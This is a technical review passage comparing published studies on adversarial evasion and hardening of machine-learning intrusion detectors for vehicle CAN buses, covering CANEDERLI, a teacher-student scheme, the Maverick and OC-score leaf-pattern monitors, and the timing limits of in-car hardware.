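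Li, Lin and Xiong (2021) attacked a detector that reads decoded CAN signals. According to *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks* (Zenden, Wang and colleagues, 2023), 98% of their attempts evaded the detector with FGSM and 99% with BIM. Their defence retrains the detector in rounds. Each round adds altered messages to the training set, then trains on a sample of old and new messages together.

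In *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) refined adversarial training by skipping altered examples that the detector already labels correctly with high confidence. They used half an hour of traffic from a Kia Soul, cut into 1,894 overlapping ten-second windows, and put one second of random signal values into half of them. After retraining on FGSM examples alone, their LSTM detector was 99.47% accurate on unaltered windows and at least 98.95% accurate against four attack methods, three of which it had not been trained on.

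These results are encouraging, but the scores differ by very few windows. If a fifth of the windows were used for testing, 99.47% would mean two errors and 98.95% would mean four. Random values are also relatively easy to detect, as the Milan group's near-perfect results on fuzzing showed.

Zenden and colleagues compared four detectors on recordings from a Hyundai Sonata. They generated all the altered messages using the simplest one, a small neural network that takes one message at a time as input, and limited the changes so that each attack could still work. A flood, for instance, had to keep its high priority and its rate. Even so, changing two features was typically enough to hide a flood message. The same messages evaded an ensemble of five simple classifiers and a convolutional network that takes the identifiers of 29 consecutive messages as input.

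An LSTM network that predicts the next message was robust to evasion. Zenden and colleagues suggest this is because it relies on relations between messages, which remain when single messages are changed. However, it was the worst of the four models at detecting unaltered floods.

Zenden and colleagues retrained the other three detectors, and the altered messages then had almost no effect. The small network raised slightly more false alarms, and the ensemble did slightly worse on unaltered traffic. But the altered messages in the final test were made with the same method as those in the retraining set, using the original network. The study left attacks designed against the retrained detectors to future work, so it shows only that a detector can learn to recognise one known kind of alteration.

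### CANEDERLI

In *CANEDERLI*, Marchiori and Conti (2024) aimed to test a more realistic attacker, who can read traffic and inject messages through the diagnostic port or a compromised wireless connection, but can't inspect the detector, query it or see its training data. This attacker knows only which kinds of attack the detector can identify. For comparison, they also tested attackers who know more.

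Marchiori and Conti used the public Survival dataset, as Zenden and colleagues did. It contains floods, fuzzing and false values recorded in a Hyundai Sonata, a Kia Soul and a Chevrolet Spark. For each car, they trained three small networks to sort single messages into four classes, one normal and three malicious. All nine detectors had F1 scores of at least 0.993 on unaltered messages.

They then hardened the detectors in two ways. The first, fine-tuning, continues training a finished detector on altered messages. The second, their own method, is adaptive online adversarial training, which alters messages throughout training. The network first learns from a batch of unaltered messages. The training program then uses FGSM, FGSM with a random start, BIM and PGD to alter that batch to fool the network in its current state, and the network learns from the results. The permitted change grows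 from almost nothing to its maximum during each pass through the data.

The F1 scores of the LSTM detectors, averaged over the three cars, are typical:

| Training | Unaltered | White-box attack | Grey-box attack | Black-box attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.997 | 0.254 | 0.294 | 0.283 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.367 | 0.963 | 0.804 | 0.661 |
| Online | 0.998 | 0.941 | 0.808 | 0.673 |

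Guessing at random among four equally common classes would score about 0.25, so under attack the ordinary detectors could barely tell the classes apart. Fine-tuning restored their performance under attack but made them perform badly on unaltered messages. Online training gave good results on both altered and unaltered messages, though the convolutional network scored lower under white-box attacks than it did after fine-tuning (0.880 compared with 0.997).

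The black-box column may overstate the effect of the attack. Marchiori and Conti simulated a black-box attacker by altering messages with a different network trained on a different car. The detector therefore had to classify another car's traffic, with unfamiliar identifiers and payloads, and would probably have scored badly even on unaltered messages. A real attacker would send messages that suit the target car. The mismatch between cars may be why black-box attacks appear about as damaging as white-box ones, whereas Longari and colleagues found that full knowledge tripled the loss of recall.

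The same four attack methods also appear in training and testing, as in the experiment by Zenden and colleagues. Because the F1 score is calculated over four classes, it penalises a detector for mistaking a flooding attack for fuzzing, even though the detector would still raise an alarm.

### Altered messages that no car could send

In the master's thesis *Adapt or Get Schooled* (Politecnico di Milano, 2024–25), Viti rebuilt the online method and found faults in the original code. The most serious fault was in how the code used the software library that altered the messages. The library is designed for inputs between 0 and 1 and forces its output into that range, but Marchiori and Conti gave it raw identifiers and length codes, which are whole numbers far above 1. The payload bits started in the right range, but the library could turn them into fractions, and each bit must be exactly 0 or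 1. Many of the altered messages therefore could not exist on a CAN bus.

Another fault affected the identifiers before any attack. The code converted these hexadecimal numbers by deleting the letters A to F, which serve as digits, so identifiers that differed only in their letters became the same number.

Viti doesn't calculate how far these faults distort the published scores, but they could explain some unexpected results. An attack that overwrites the identifier removes one of the detector's best clues, which could explain a fall to the level of guessing. Impossible values would also make altered messages easy to recognise, which may be why the fine-tuned detectors scored far better on altered messages than on unaltered ones. Learning to spot these values would not help a detector against an attacker who sends valid messages.

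The corrected version changes only the payload bytes of malicious messages and rounds them to valid values at every step of the search. It also simplifies the detection task to classifying each message as malicious or harmless.

### A separate teacher

Viti also objects to CANEDERLI on conceptual grounds. The method uses the network being trained to produce its own altered messages, but early in training that network has no sensible decision boundary to attack, so the messages teach it little and can make training unstable. He proposes training one network in the ordinary way, freezing it, and using this "teacher" to produce the altered messages for a second network, the student.

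Both schemes minimise the same average loss for each message $x$ with label $y$:

$$\frac{1}{1+|A|}\left(L(f(x), y) + \sum_{a \in A} L(f(x_a), y)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the network in training, $A$ is the set of attack methods and $x_a$ is the message altered by method $a$. The training program computes $x_a$ against $f$ in the corrected CANEDERLI and against the frozen network in the teacher scheme. With four methods, the original form of a malicious message carries only a fifth of that message's total weight in training. The program leaves harmless messages unaltered and repeats them to keep the two classes in proportion.

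Viti tested both schemes on the three Survival cars and on a Chevrolet Impala and a Subaru Forester from another public dataset, can-train-and-test. For each car, he trained a small network that reads single messages, plus a convolutional network and an LSTM that read windows of 40 messages. He split the Survival recordings by time so no test message came from the middle of a stretch used for training.

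On the Impala, the ordinary single-message network never raised an alarm, and neither did the student network that learned from it. The corrected CANEDERLI produced a network that caught a third of the attacks on that car but also raised 21,372 false alarms.

### Detection of unaltered attacks, and false alarms

Averaged over the five cars, hardening did not reduce detection on unaltered traffic:

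| Detector | Ordinary F1 | Corrected CANEDERLI | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-message network | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Convolutional network | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| LSTM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Viti proposes that the altered copies stop the networks from fitting the training data too closely. That is plausible for the single-message network, whose recall on the Kia Soul rose from 54% to 97% under both schemes. The LSTM's gain is less convincing because it comes entirely from the Impala, where the ordinary version had raised 10,347 false alarms. On the other four cars, the hardened LSTM detectors scored the same or slightly worse.

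The Impala and Forester results are also fragile. Each attack on these cars has only two distinct malicious payloads in the training data and two others in the test data, all repeated many times. A detector tends to catch both test payloads, one or neither, so a small change in training can change the score a lot.

False alarms matter more to a carmaker than these averages suggest. Hossain and Moriano warn that too many can trigger unnecessary countermeasures, and Zenden and colleagues point out that a car has no security team on hand to check an alarm, so an automatic response could shut down working functions. Viti's counts show no uniform effect. Of his 30 hardened detectors, 13 raised more false alarms than their ordinary counterparts, 10 raised fewer and 7 raised the same number. Some of the largest changes were:

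| Detector and car | Harmless inputs flagged: ordinary → corrected CANEDERLI → teacher | Recall, in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-message network, Spark | 0.003% → 2.1% → 2.3% | 86% → 100% → 100% |
| Single-message network, Soul | 0.6% → 0.2% → 0.2% | 54% → 97% → 97% |
| Convolutional network, Forester | 0.1% → 0.1% → 1.0% | 14% → 19% → 23% |
| LSTM, Forester | 1.4% → 0.03% → 0.5% | 34% → 29% → 29% |
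| LSTM, Impala | 7.5% → 0.1% → 0.1% | 78% → 80% → 77% |

On the Spark, false alarms rose from 2 to 1,568 and 1,650. On a bus as busy as the Alfa Romeo Giulia's, which carries 2,500 messages a second, a 2.1% rate would mean more than fifty false alarms every second. The hardened networks missed no attacks on the Spark. Much of the change may therefore amount to a lower alarm threshold. Viti didn't hold the false-alarm rate fixed, so it is unclear how much recall would remain if a carmaker raised the threshold again.

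False alarms increased most consistently for the convolutional networks, in nine of ten cases, although several of those increases were of one or two alarms.

CANEDERLI's original scores could easily have hidden such an increase in false alarms, because Marchiori and Conti balanced their four classes, so only a quarter of their test messages were harmless. Flagging 2% of harmless messages barely changes the F1 score on that mixture, but it would make the detector unusable on real traffic.

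### Resistance to evasion

Viti tested the finished detectors with BIM, PGD and a version of DeepFool adapted to CAN data, computing new altered messages against each detector. His white-box rate is the share of malicious inputs that a detector catches at first but misses after alteration. His grey-box rate covers only messages that have already fooled another detector for the same car (the surrogate), and is the share of these that also pass the target. Because the two rates have different bases, a higher grey-box rate doesn't mean that the attacker does better with less knowledge. For example, if 10% of the messages fool the surrogate and 40% of those pass the target, only about 4% of all the messages get through.

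The grey-box rate also includes messages that the target would have missed unaltered. On the Forester, the ordinary single-message network missed 85% of unaltered attacks, and 85% of the altered ones passed it. On the Impala, where the same network never raised an alarm, the rate was 100%. Neither figure says anything about evasion. The next table therefore averages Viti's results for only the Sonata, Soul and Spark, on which most of the ordinary detectors worked well:

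| Detector | White-box: ordinary → corrected CANEDERLI → teacher | Grey-box, in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-message network | 9% → 8% → 10% | 83% → 23% → 29% |
| Convolutional network | 3% → 1% → 2% | 15% → 6% → 8% |
| LSTM | 7% → 2% → 4% | 17% → 7% → 11% |

On these cars, both schemes cut grey-box evasion substantially, and the corrected CANEDERLI beat the teacher for every type of detector. In Viti's averages over all five cars, the teacher did slightly better against white-box attacks on the single-message network and the LSTM, and against grey-box attacks on the convolutional network. Those leads depend on the two cars whose data are hardest to interpret.

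The single-message network seems to gain nothing from adversarial training against white-box attacks. Over all five cars, its evasion rate rises from 11% to 23% with the teacher and 27% with the corrected CANEDERLI. Viti attributes this mostly to how he measured it. A hardened network catches more attacks to begin with, including borderline ones that are easy to hide again. The Impala also distorts the average, because the attacker could hide nearly every message that the hardened network caught on that car. Without it, the corrected CANEDERLI's rate is 9%, slightly below the ordinary network's.

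The Spark results suggest a further reason. White-box attacks got no messages past the ordinary network, but 99.99% of the messages altered to fool other detectors passed it. An attacker with full knowledge could have sent those messages, so the white-box attacks got nothing through because their search failed, as it often did against CANdito. The ordinary network was already easy to evade, and hardening probably helped it more than the white-box column shows. The grey-box rate fell to 17% with the corrected CANEDERLI and 34% with the teacher.

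Even before hardening, the window-based detectors resisted evasion better than the single-message network. On these three cars, an unhardened convolutional network let through a smaller share of transferred messages than a hardened single-message network. Reading more context may therefore improve resistance to evasion as much as adversarial training does, though it needs a larger input and usually more computing.

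### Larger changes and unfamiliar methods

On the Sonata, the convolutional network hardened with the corrected CANEDERLI had a serious weakness to DeepFool, the only method in Viti's tests that he did not use in training. Messages altered with BIM or PGD against other detectors never fooled this network, but 58% to 80% of those altered with DeepFool against the three LSTM detectors did. For the teacher's convolutional network, the range was 74% to 88%. Both networks had caught every attack on this car before the messages were altered.

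The size of the changes probably explains more of this than the method. Training covered changes of up to a fifth of a byte's range, but these averaged roughly a quarter to a third. DeepFool messages computed on the single-message networks changed bytes by about an eighth of the range and never fooled the network hardened by the corrected CANEDERLI. The hardened detectors seem to have learned to resist changes up to a certain size, and an attacker who accepts larger ones can still evade them. Whether a larger change undermines the attack depends on the message. It makes no difference to a flood or to random fuzzing, but it could spoil a false speed reading.

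Viti found that hardening reduced the number of successful evasions, but small changes still worked in some cases. The remaining white-box evasions did not consistently need larger changes or a longer search. He suggests training with smaller changes and more steps, and regards his results as a lower limit on what the method can achieve. However, the DeepFool results on the Sonata suggest that training with smaller changes could leave the detector even less protected against large ones.

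No study here tested the hardened detectors against a black-box attacker in a way that isolates evasion. Viti omitted that case because splitting his data further would have left too little for training. He cites Longari and colleagues, who found that black-box and grey-box attackers did about equally well, but that result was for unhardened detectors.

### Hardened detectors as a source of attacks

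Messages that fool a hardened detector are usually more likely to fool others too. When Viti altered messages to fool ordinary convolutional networks, 30% of those that succeeded also passed the other detectors for the same car. The share was 56% for networks hardened with the corrected CANEDERLI and 37% for those hardened with a teacher. For the LSTM, it rose from 44% to 56% with the corrected CANEDERLI and fell slightly with the teacher.

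A likely reason is that hardening removes the weaknesses specific to one network, so the attacks that still work exploit weaknesses the detectors share, such as difficulty recognizing a malicious payload that closely resembles a normal one.

The danger is smaller than the transfer percentages suggest, because fewer messages evade a hardened network. An attacker could hide about 11% of the detected attacks from an ordinary convolutional network and 5% from one hardened with the corrected CANEDERLI. Multiplying these figures by the shares that transfer gives roughly 3% in both cases, so the number of threatening messages stays about the same. However, a message that evades the hardened network is more likely to transfer, which would matter to an attacker who gets only a few tries.

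### What retraining costs

Adversarial training doesn't change a network's size or speed, so the extra computation happens during development and not in the car. In Viti's version of CANEDERLI, altering a batch with four methods takes up to about 22 gradient computations, and learning from the original and its four copies takes 5 more. Ordinary training needs one per batch. For networks this small, the extra computation is practical on a desktop computer, though Viti didn't publish training times.

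The teacher scheme could save some of this work. A frozen teacher does not change between passes, so a developer could store its altered messages and reuse them, although Viti regenerated them each time. Dang and colleagues reduce the work by discarding easy examples and stopping once accuracy under FGSM no longer improves on held-out data.

A carmaker would also have to repeat the training for each model line, because identifiers and payload layouts differ even between cars from the same manufacturer. It would need to collect labelled attacks on each model, which requires a test car, special equipment and precautions against accidents. All the detectors hardened in these studies learn from labelled attacks. CANdito and the other anomaly detectors train only on normal traffic, so this form of adversarial training does not directly apply to them.

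Altered copies can't replace missing recordings, because they vary the payloads of attacks that someone has already carried out. A detector trained on two malicious payloads for an attack, plus eight altered versions of them, still learns very little about other ways to carry out that attack.

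## Maverick: detecting evasion of tree-based detectors

Gerlach (2025) notes that defences for tree models rely largely on adversarial training. Maverick, a prototype from Linköping University, instead leaves the trained detector unchanged and adds a monitor that raises an alarm when a message takes an unusual route through the trees. In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) chose tree ensembles because people can read their rules and they often detect intrusions better than neural networks do. The ROAD experiments showed that small changes to a payload can easily defeat tree ensembles.

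### Leaf patterns

A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to a message until it reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's vote. An ensemble of three trees therefore sends each message to three leaves. In an invented detector, tree 1 tests whether byte A is above 100, tree 2 whether byte B is above 60, and tree 3 whether byte C is above 30. In each tree, "no" leads to leaf 1, a vote for harmless, and "yes" leads to leaf 2, a vote for malicious. The detector classifies the message by majority vote.

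| Message | A, B, C | Leaves | Verdict | Seen in training with this verdict? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 80, 40, 10 | 1-1-1 | Harmless | Yes |
| Harmless, high A | 110, 40, 10 | 2-1-1 | Harmless | Yes |
| Forged | 103, 62, 200 | 2-2-2 | Malicious | Yes |
| Forged, then altered | 99, 59, 200 | 1-1-2 | Harmless | No |

Small changes to bytes A and B switch two votes, so the altered message passes. But byte C still sends it to leaf 2 of the third tree, and no harmless training message produced the pattern 1-1-2.

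Three such trees allow only eight patterns, but real ensembles allow far more than any training set can cover. *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) counted 385,214 possible patterns in eight trees for a housing dataset with only 20,600 examples. The dataset had eight features, as many as a CAN payload has bytes. An ordinary harmless input mostly reaches leaves that predict "harmless". An attacker changes a few values to switch enough leaves to flip the ensemble's prediction, which often produces an unusual mixture of leaves.

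Their method, OC-score, stores the patterns of correctly classified training examples. For each new input, it finds the closest stored pattern with the same verdict and counts the trees in which the two differ. In the invented detector, the altered message scores 1 and the others score 0. Devos and colleagues proved that altered inputs score higher on average, but the proof assumes that these inputs produce unusual patterns, which has to be tested experimentally.

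An earlier version, *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022), tested this on eight public datasets, none from cars. OC-score distinguished altered from ordinary inputs better overall than four alternatives. One alternative flagged inputs for which the ensemble's prediction was uncertain, but this worked well only when the change was barely large enough to cross the decision boundary. On one dataset, the average uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.017 for ordinary inputs and 0.68 for barely altered ones. With larger changes it fell to 0.008, below the level for ordinary inputs, even though the predictions were wrong.

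### A network in place of the search

OC-score compares every message with all the stored patterns of its class, which takes too long on a busy bus. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani first tried faster approximate searches, but these raised too many false alarms. They then trained an autoencoder to rebuild the stored patterns. It should rebuild familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, and Maverick measures the error as

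$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big(|l_i-\hat{l}_i|,\,1\big)\right)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of trees, $l_i$ the number of the leaf that the message reached in tree $i$, and $\hat{l}_i$ the autoencoder's version of it. The cap of 1 is there because leaf numbers are only names, and leaf 9 is no more different from leaf 2 than leaf 3 is. If all the numbers are whole, the sum counts the trees that differ, and the score is that count divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If the autoencoder rebuilt 1-1-2 as 1-1-1, the score would be $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

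The paper proves that this formula puts patterns in the same order as OC-score and calls the two methods mathematically equivalent. However, the proof assumes that each pattern is compared with its closest stored pattern, while Maverick compares it with the autoencoder's output. The proof therefore establishes equivalence only for the distance measure, and only tests can show how well the autoencoder replaces the search for the closest stored pattern.

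### Naming the original attack

Once the monitor flags a message as altered, Maverick estimates what type of attack it was before the change. It uses small autoencoders, each trained on one type of attack, and picks the type whose autoencoder rebuilds the message best. This can work because an altered message usually keeps most of its original features, as with byte C, which is still 200 in the invented example. Maverick does not recover the original bytes in this step.

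Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani designed Maverick to fit a reporting scheme from AUTOSAR, a partnership that sets standards for car software. A sensor in the car reports a suspicious event, another component filters it, and a third forwards it to the manufacturer's security centre. Besides flagging a message that looks altered, Maverick identifies the type of attack it began as, such as spoofing. An analyst at the centre can then compare the message with others of that type and see which bytes the attacker changed, which would help in deciding what the detector should learn next.

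Maverick identified the correct attack type for 93.3% of detected messages in one case study and for all of them in the other, averaged over the attack types. It can only choose from types it has learned, so it would mislabel a new attack as one of those. The paper doesn't explain what Maverick would report for a harmless message altered to cause a false alarm.

### The two case studies

Both case studies used recordings from real cars, and the protected model in each was an ensemble of 254 trees with a maximum depth of 10. The Genesis uses CAN FD, a newer version of the CAN bus that allows longer messages and higher speeds.

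| | 2019 Ford | 2021 Genesis G80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | CIC-IoV-2024 | HCRL-CAN-FD |
| Attacks | Spoofing, flooding | Flooding, fuzzing, malfunction |
| Detector | Random forest | XGBoost |
| Recall, OC-score | 100% | 100% |
| Recall, Maverick | 100% | 99.8–100% |
| False alarms, OC-score | 0.0% | 0.0–0.1% |
| False alarms, Maverick | 0.0% | 0.0–0.3% |
| Time per message, OC-score | 6,299 µs | 31,539 µs |
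| Time per message, Maverick | 74 µs | 56 µs |

The ranges cover five rounds of testing. In each round, the researchers used three-fifths of the data to train the detector, a fifth to train a surrogate from which they computed altered messages, and the last fifth for testing. Half the test messages were altered. Maverick did slightly worse than OC-score on the Genesis, although the abstract describes their accuracy as identical. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani attribute Maverick's weakest round to an autoencoder that needed a little more training.

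These were easy datasets. Both detectors' accuracy on unaltered messages rounded to 1.000, whereas similar tree models caught only 89% of the attacks on ROAD. On more difficult traffic, ordinary messages would probably reach more mixed sets of leaves and be harder to tell from altered ones. The paper gives no recall for the unprotected detectors on altered messages, so it doesn't show how many attacks would have got through without the monitor. It also doesn't report a check that the altered messages would still have affected a car.

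Maverick's false-alarm rate on the Genesis averaged about 0.1%. On a bus with the Alfa Romeo Giulia's 2,500 messages a second, that would mean two or three false alarms every second. Even the Ford's 0.0% could mean one a second at that message rate, because any rate below 0.05% rounds to 0.0%. The filter in the AUTOSAR scheme might remove isolated alarms, but the study didn't test this.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani also varied the share of altered messages from 0% to 10% and found that detection stayed consistent. Real attacks could be much rarer. If one message in 10,000 were altered, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms for each altered message.

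Maverick's clearest improvement over OC-score is speed. It was 85 times faster on the Ford and 563 times faster on the Genesis. By the paper's calculation, a full bus carries a message every 112 microseconds on both fast CAN and CAN FD, so Maverick could keep up with the traffic and OC-score could not. Devos and colleagues found in 2022 that storing about a tenth of the patterns hardly harmed detection, but if OC-score's time fell in proportion, it would still need 630 microseconds on the Ford.

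The timings come from a PC with an Intel i7 processor. A processor half as fast would need about 149 microseconds per message on the Ford data and miss the 112-microsecond limit for a full bus, although real traffic is often lighter. On memory, the paper says only that the large autoencoder uses "a fair bit of RAM" and suggests replacing it with several smaller ones. Training took between 21 and 199 minutes without a graphics processor. A carmaker would have to repeat the training whenever it retrained the detector or normal traffic changed.

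### Dependence on the ensemble

The same researchers had obtained much worse results from leaf patterns a year earlier. *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2024) introduced Iceman, which does not use leaves. Before the detector goes into service, Iceman searches for regions of the input space where a small change to a known message would reverse the verdict. It then flags any message in or near such a region. The study compared it with OC-score and with GROOT, a way of training forests that chooses thresholds to withstand small changes. The table gives accuracy on equal numbers of altered and unaltered inputs:

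| Traffic | Trees in the detector | GROOT | OC-score | Iceman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floods on a computer network | 50 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Connected devices | 25 | 85% | 97% | 98% |
| Hyundai Sonata | 50 | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 2019 Ford | 25 | 74% | 56% | 100% |

On the Ford dataset, OC-score was 56% accurate with 25 trees in one study and 100% accurate with 254 trees in the Maverick study. More trees give an altered message more chances to land in an unexpected leaf, but the attack settings also differed between the studies. The number of trees can't fully explain the difference, since OC-score did well with 25 trees on connected devices and badly with 50 on network floods.

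Maverick relies on the same patterns, and its published tests all use 254 trees. A carmaker that shrank the ensemble to fit a control unit would therefore have to retest the monitor, even if the smaller ensemble classified ordinary traffic just as well.

Iceman's scores may somewhat overstate its performance. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tuned the alarm thresholds of Iceman and OC-score for the best detection in these experiments, and they used the same verification tool to find Iceman's regions and to generate altered inputs. The Maverick paper doesn't compare the two systems.

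### Earlier hardening by retraining

A decade before Maverick, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) built the defence into the trees in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. They trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and calculated the smallest change that would fool each one, measured by the number of pixels changed, the total change, the straight-line distance and the largest change to any pixel. Boosted trees and random forests were among the most accurate models but the easiest to evade by all four measures.

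Their remedy, adversarial boosting, adds altered images to the training data as the ensemble grows. Before building each new tree, the program altered all 11,876 training images to make the existing trees misclassify them, changing up to 28 of the 784 pixels in each image. It then trained the next tree on the original and altered images, all correctly labeled. After 1,000 trees, training had used more than 11 million altered images.

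After hardening, the error rate on 1,990 test images fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, a difference of one image. But hardening again required a larger model, because the tree depth had to increase from 4 to 6, which allows four times as many leaves.

The hardened ensemble was the most difficult to evade of all the models tested when measured by the number of pixels changed, but it was easier to evade than before hardening by the other three measures. The exact calculation for the hardened ensemble did not finish within a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the smallest change found in an hour. Smaller changes may exist and could only make the ensemble look worse, so the improvement is less certain than the deterioration.

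In later work, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2024) also reported that adversarial training made their tree ensembles easier to evade, but they published no figures. Lindqvist (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Decision Trees and a Symmetry Defense*, found that training boosted trees on more examples can lower their measured resistance. Lindqvist attributes this partly to a fault in the usual way of measuring resistance, so a lower score after retraining need not mean a weaker detector.

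GROOT, which changes how the trees choose their thresholds, caught 94% of attacks on the 2019 Ford but had a false-alarm rate of 89%. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani think that it enlarged the regions marked "attack" until they covered most harmless traffic. Maverick avoids such side effects because it leaves the trees unchanged, and it needs no altered messages for training. However, it requires an extra autoencoder, and its monitor may add false alarms.

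### An attacker who knows about the monitor

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani assume an attacker who has taken over a control unit, knows what type of detector the car uses and which features it reads, and can train a surrogate. This attacker tries to fool the tree ensemble without taking the monitor into account, and the paper doesn't test an attacker who knows the monitor is there. It discusses tampering with the monitor's training data or internal workings, and recommends checking where the data came from.

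Devos and colleagues don't include an informed attacker in their main experiments either, and they warn in their 2022 paper that OC-score "may also inspire novel strategies" for altering inputs. The near-perfect recall in the two case studies therefore applies to attackers who are unaware of the monitor.

A carmaker can't expect either the monitor or the detector to stay secret, and Maverick's code is already public. But adding the monitor can't make evasion easier, as long as the car treats its alarms like the detector's own. A forged message would have to pass the tree ensemble and also score below the monitor's threshold, so the smallest change that evades detection can't shrink. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, as the digit experiment showed.

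How much the change would grow is unknown. Measuring it would require computing altered messages with the monitor in place, at a fixed false-alarm rate, and checking that they still have their intended effect on the car.

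## What a car's computer can run

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani timed Maverick on a PC, and most of the other detectors covered so far also ran on desktop hardware. A control unit has a slower processor and much less memory, and its main job is to run the engine, brakes or lights. Khandelwal and Shreejith (2025), in *SecCAN*, warn that a learned detector running as ordinary software can take processor time from these functions. These constraints limit which detectors a carmaker can choose and which defences it can add.

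### The time available for each message

A detector that checks every message has to finish each one, on average, before the next arrives. Davis, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis*, give the maximum length in bits of a message with an 11-bit identifier and $s$ data bytes:

$$34 + 8s + 13 + \left\lfloor \frac{34 + 8s - 1}{4} \right\rfloor$$

The last term counts stuff bits. The sender inserts one after five consecutive identical bits, because six in a row signal an error. A full message of eight bytes has 111 bits without stuff bits and 135 with the maximum of 24. Engine and chassis networks typically run at 500 kilobits per second, so a full message takes 0.22 to 0.27 milliseconds. A saturated bus carries about 3,700 to 4,500 such messages a second.

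Normal traffic stays below the bus's capacity. Davis and colleagues report that careful design allows a load of around 80%, or roughly 3,000 to 3,600 full messages a second, and Davis adds in *Real-Time Scheduling and Automotive Networks* that manufacturers rarely achieve such loads. But an attacker can fill the bus, and can send more messages per second by making them shorter. A message with no data bytes has at most 55 bits, so more than 9,000 fit into a second. CANdito takes 0.45 milliseconds per message, so it could check only about half the messages even on a bus saturated with full ones.

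A detector that processes messages in blocks can keep up with the traffic and still raise its alarms late, because it has to wait for each block to fill. *Deep Defence on Wheels* describes an autoencoder that processes a block of 100 identifiers in 0.42 milliseconds, but 100 full messages take 22 to 27 milliseconds to arrive, even on a saturated bus.

### Lightweight CAN detectors

*Detection of Cyberattacks in In-Vehicle Networks Using a Hierarchical Federated Learning Framework* (Althunayyan, 2025), a Cardiff doctoral thesis, lists three requirements that earlier work often overlooked: robustness, limited resources and the deployment environment. It proposes a two-stage detector. A small classifier looks for known attacks, then an autoencoder trained on normal traffic checks every message the classifier passed as normal.

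| | Classifier | Autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjustable parameters | 517 | 253,065 |
| Size | 0.03 MB | 2.95 MB |
| Time per message | 0.008 ms | 0.031 ms |

Althunayyan compares the total of 0.039 milliseconds with a 10-millisecond limit based on US Department of Transportation guidance for safety warnings. That limit is far too loose for a detector on a CAN bus, since a detector that spent 10 milliseconds on each message could check only 100 a second. The measured time would also meet the stricter limit of 0.22 milliseconds, but it comes from a desktop-class Intel i7 processor with 31 GB of memory, processing messages in batches of 256. A saturated bus needs at least 57 milliseconds to deliver 256 full messages, so waiting for the batch would alone exceed the 10-millisecond limit. Checking messages one at a time avoids the wait but usually takes longer per message.

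Memory is less of a problem. Althunayyan notes that vehicle computers can have more than 1 GB, though a central gateway is more likely to have this much than a unit that controls a door. The parameters need only about 1 MB at four bytes each, so the saved files probably also include values used only in training.

The classifier's F1 score on the Car Hacking dataset exceeded 99%. A decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and a nearest-neighbour classifier all reached 100%, so this dataset is of little use for judging how small a detector can be before it starts to miss harder attacks.

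The autoencoder is small and fast, and it caught 99.99% of the attacks in the Car Hacking dataset without having trained on any of them. It also flagged 234,594 of 14,237,958 harmless messages, or 1.6%. The thesis prints this rate as 0.016%, apparently by adding a percent sign to the fraction 0.016. At the Alfa Romeo Giulia's 2,500 messages a second, the correct rate would mean about 41 false alarms every second. On a second public dataset, the autoencoder flagged 5.9% of harmless messages and caught only 29% of spoofed ones, even though the attack involved no optimisation. In the thesis's example, a spoofed message differs from a genuine one by a single unit in one byte.

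#### Detectors built into a chip

Khandelwal and Shreejith built the detector into the CAN controller, the circuit that receives messages from the bus, to avoid burdening the control unit. They used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a developer can reconfigure. Their small neural network classifies each message 36.5 microseconds after its last data byte arrives, before the controller has finished receiving the message, even at CAN's top speed of 1 megabit per second. It was 99.993% accurate on the flooding and fuzzing attacks in the Car Hacking dataset. Processing each message used 0.074 millijoules of energy, compared with 1.29 for MTH-IDS, the tree-based detector, on a Raspberry Pi 3.

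This speed requires about 78 times the logic of an ordinary controller. The controller with the detector used 68,888 lookup tables, the basic units of logic on such a chip, while the plain controller used 887. Khandelwal and Shreejith still call the overhead limited because it takes up less than 30% of their development chip.

*Deep Defence on Wheels*, from the same group, runs two detectors on the same kind of chip. One is a classifier with about 6,200 parameters that takes 0.25 milliseconds per message, just about fast enough for a saturated bus. The other is the autoencoder that reads blocks of 100 identifiers. It saves computation by ignoring the payload, so it may miss attacks that change only the payload, such as a forged speed reading under its usual identifier, even if the attacker makes no effort to evade it.

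### Driver monitors on small boards

A camera-based driver monitor has far more time for each decision than a CAN detector, but it needs a much larger model. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (Ahsani and Khalaj, 2025) describes a monitor that recognises 17 kinds of behaviour, including phone use, yawning and sleep. Its network has 15.8 million parameters, about 30,000 times as many as Althunayyan's classifier.

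The model ran in moving cars on two inexpensive boards, using 8-bit arithmetic. It processed about 16 frames a second on the Raspberry Pi 5, a small general-purpose computer, and about 25 on the Google Coral board, which has an accelerator chip for neural networks.

| Time per frame | Raspberry Pi 5 | Coral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capturing and preparing the image | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Running the network | 38 ms | 22 ms |
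| Deciding and displaying | 9 ms | 8 ms |
| Total | 57 ms | 40 ms |

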